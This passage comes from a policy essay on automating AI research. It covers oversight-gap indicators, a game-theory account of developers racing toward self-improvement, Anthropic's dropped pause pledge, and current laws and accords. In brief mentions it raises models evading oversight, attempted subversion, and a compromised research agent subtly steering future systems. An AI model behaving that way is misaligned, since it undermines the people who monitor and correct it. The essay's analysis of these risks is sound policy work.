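The indicators are meant to reveal an *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by giving researchers more time to check results, or widen it by producing more work than they can check. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the indicators together. If AI plays a growing part in major decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, the two trends together are more worrying than either alone.

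Computing's share of research spending is one of the easiest measures to report, because companies already track their spending. As AI replaces staff, spending should shift from salaries to computing. But if a company that spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else doubles its computing budget to train a larger model, computing's share rises from 75 to 86 percent without AI taking over any more of the work.

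Some indicators may also barely change when progress speeds up most. Suppose AI does 95 percent of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, making the process 20 times as fast as before. If AI then does half of the remaining work too, automation rises only from 95 to 97.5 percent, but the speed doubles, to 40 times the original. Chan and colleagues warn of this problem and note that many of their indicators show automation only after it has happened.

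Companies might also understate the figures to avoid government intervention, so outsiders would need to check them. Because some of the information is commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report it to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. The best candidates for such reporting are AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts at subversion, how computing power is used, and the share of spending that goes to computing.

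RAND's approach also suits cases where nobody knows how fast AI will improve. Sarma and colleagues look for policies that would work well across many plausible paths of AI development, so that governments need not rely on one forecast. They identify several gaps in reporting, including that no leading developer systematically reports what share of its research AI does or how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs.

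They also warn that research agents have the same access to a company's code, data and models as trusted insiders do. An attacker who compromised an agent could subtly influence future systems. Companies therefore have a reason to restrict and monitor these agents even if recursive self-improvement never happens.

### Why developers who know the risk may go ahead

A developer may accept that self-improvement is dangerous and still start it because a competitor might. The table assigns numbers to Conitzer's game, in which a developer gains 1 by starting a self-improvement process and each process does expected damage of *r* to both developers. In the last row, a second process adds no further damage.

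| Damage from each process | Both start | Only one starts | Neither starts | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼, adding up | ½ each | ¾ for the one that starts, −¼ for the other | 0 each | Start, and both gain |
| ¾, adding up | −½ each | ¼ for the one that starts, −¾ for the other | 0 each | Start, but both lose |
| 1½, adding up | −2 each | −½ for the one that starts, −1½ for the other | 0 each | Hold back |
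| 1½, not adding up | −½ each | −½ for the one that starts, −1½ for the other | 0 each | Do what the other does |

Only the second row is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that row, starting improves a developer's result by ¼ whether or not the other starts. A promise to hold back would not be enough, because each developer would gain by breaking it. A penalty of more than ¼ for starting would make holding back the better choice in either case.

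The last row is a *Stag Hunt*, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. A developer does best by holding back if the other does, so a believable promise to hold back could be enough. But the developer must think the chance that the other starts is below one in three, because starting always gives −½, while holding back gives −1½ if the other starts and 0 otherwise.

Mutual restraint is harder to achieve with more competitors. If ten competitors each have a 95 percent chance of holding back and decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is only about 60 percent. A single competitor that does not believe in the danger can also make it rational for a well-informed developer to start self-improvement. Embedded evaluators could help by showing each company that the others had stopped.

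Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two assumptions about damage. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between ⅔ and 1, and a Stag Hunt when it is between 1 and 2. Above 2, a developer should hold back whatever the other does. The right policy therefore depends on the value of *r*, which nobody knows.

Conitzer also suggests how developers could end up in the worse outcome of a Stag Hunt. In the example, two neighbours share a house that may be extremely flammable. They are used to lighting small candles, which have never caused a fire, but one day the shops sell only large ones. Each expects the other to keep lighting candles, so neither sees much point in stopping. AI companies have similarly grown used to everyone training the next model as soon as possible. A compulsory wait would interrupt that habit for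 all of them at once.

### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its safety policy's promise to pause if required protections were missing. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

This reasoning fits a Stag Hunt in which the others have already started. The danger then exists whether or not one more company stops, so a company that stops gives up the benefits without making anyone safer. But if each further process adds danger, stopping alone still reduces the total, and if *r* is above 1, stopping is also in the company's own interest. Anthropic's argument also depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would take its place.

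Amodei gave similar reasons in November for opposing a full pause. He wrote that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that AI has great benefits and can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely or how he would find out if he were wrong. This is a strong objection, because the promise to stop only helps if Anthropic discovers the danger.

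The old pledge only partly avoided this problem, because Anthropic still had to decide what level of ability a model had reached. Once it had decided, it was committed to a set response, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic later pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge, because some rival would always refuse.

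The six-week delay shows that Anthropic is still willing to hold back alone when the sacrifice is limited. But Anthropic chose when to begin the delay, and it will decide when its security and alignment are good enough to continue. Tech Trenches considers this discretion the main weakness of the delay. A company under more pressure from competitors could decide differently.

### What law and declarations require

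California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is one of the few laws that directly cover models used inside a company. Chan and colleagues report that large developers must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments to the state's emergency services office every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The regular reporting is partly a default precaution, but developers write the assessments themselves. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and worries that companies will give regulators one document and follow another.

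New York's RAISE Act, also passed in 2025, similarly requires developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should assess the risk of losing control of them. Because the AI Act mainly concerns models placed on the European market, it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

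None of these three requires a company to wait before using a new model for research, or to report what share of its research is done by AI. CSET similarly finds that the first transparency laws for advanced AI do not focus on indicators of automated research. Thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism* reports that Apollo Research, which studies scheming, has called for reports to the government on how much of the research loop AI companies have automated.

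The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and technology executives signed in September 2026, relies on companies to check themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board. The accord is voluntary and sets no common testing method. Business Standard's account mentions monitoring for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unauthorised access, but not for automated AI research.

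International commitments also leave out the ordinary case, in which AI improves itself without an incident. In September, the United States took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline would be useful once something had visibly gone wrong, but neither country would use it to report a company whose AI was steadily and successfully taking over its research.

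### The costs of precaution

Slowing AI also delays any good it would do. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, lists economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among the possible losses. Amodei has written that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If the AI Futures Project is right about the six-week delay, that delay should postpone such benefits, like the dangers, by only a few days. A slowdown of several years, which Lifland thinks is necessary, would cause far greater losses.

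A company that waits may also fall behind its competitors. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to rivals and cost it revenue. Its shares nevertheless rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. This suggests investors did not see the delay as a disaster, but the evidence is weak because index funds had to buy the shares that day, according to Tech Trenches.

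Many people also fear that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back their releases, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, so the gap might stay about the same.

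This reassurance applies less well to a rule that makes companies wait before using a new model internally. Such a rule slows American research but still allows a company to release the model, from which Chinese developers could learn. ChinaTalk expects restrictions on automated research or computing power to reduce the United States' lead, but probably not eliminate it. One reason some of the lead would remain is that each step in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a step takes ten times as much, for example, a company that gives up half its computing power falls behind by only about a third of a step.

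IFP suggests specifying which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research to finding new uses for existing models or making automated research safer. People could then continue to benefit from AI while its abilities grew more slowly. But this plan depends on recognising a threshold in time, which a fixed waiting period largely avoids.
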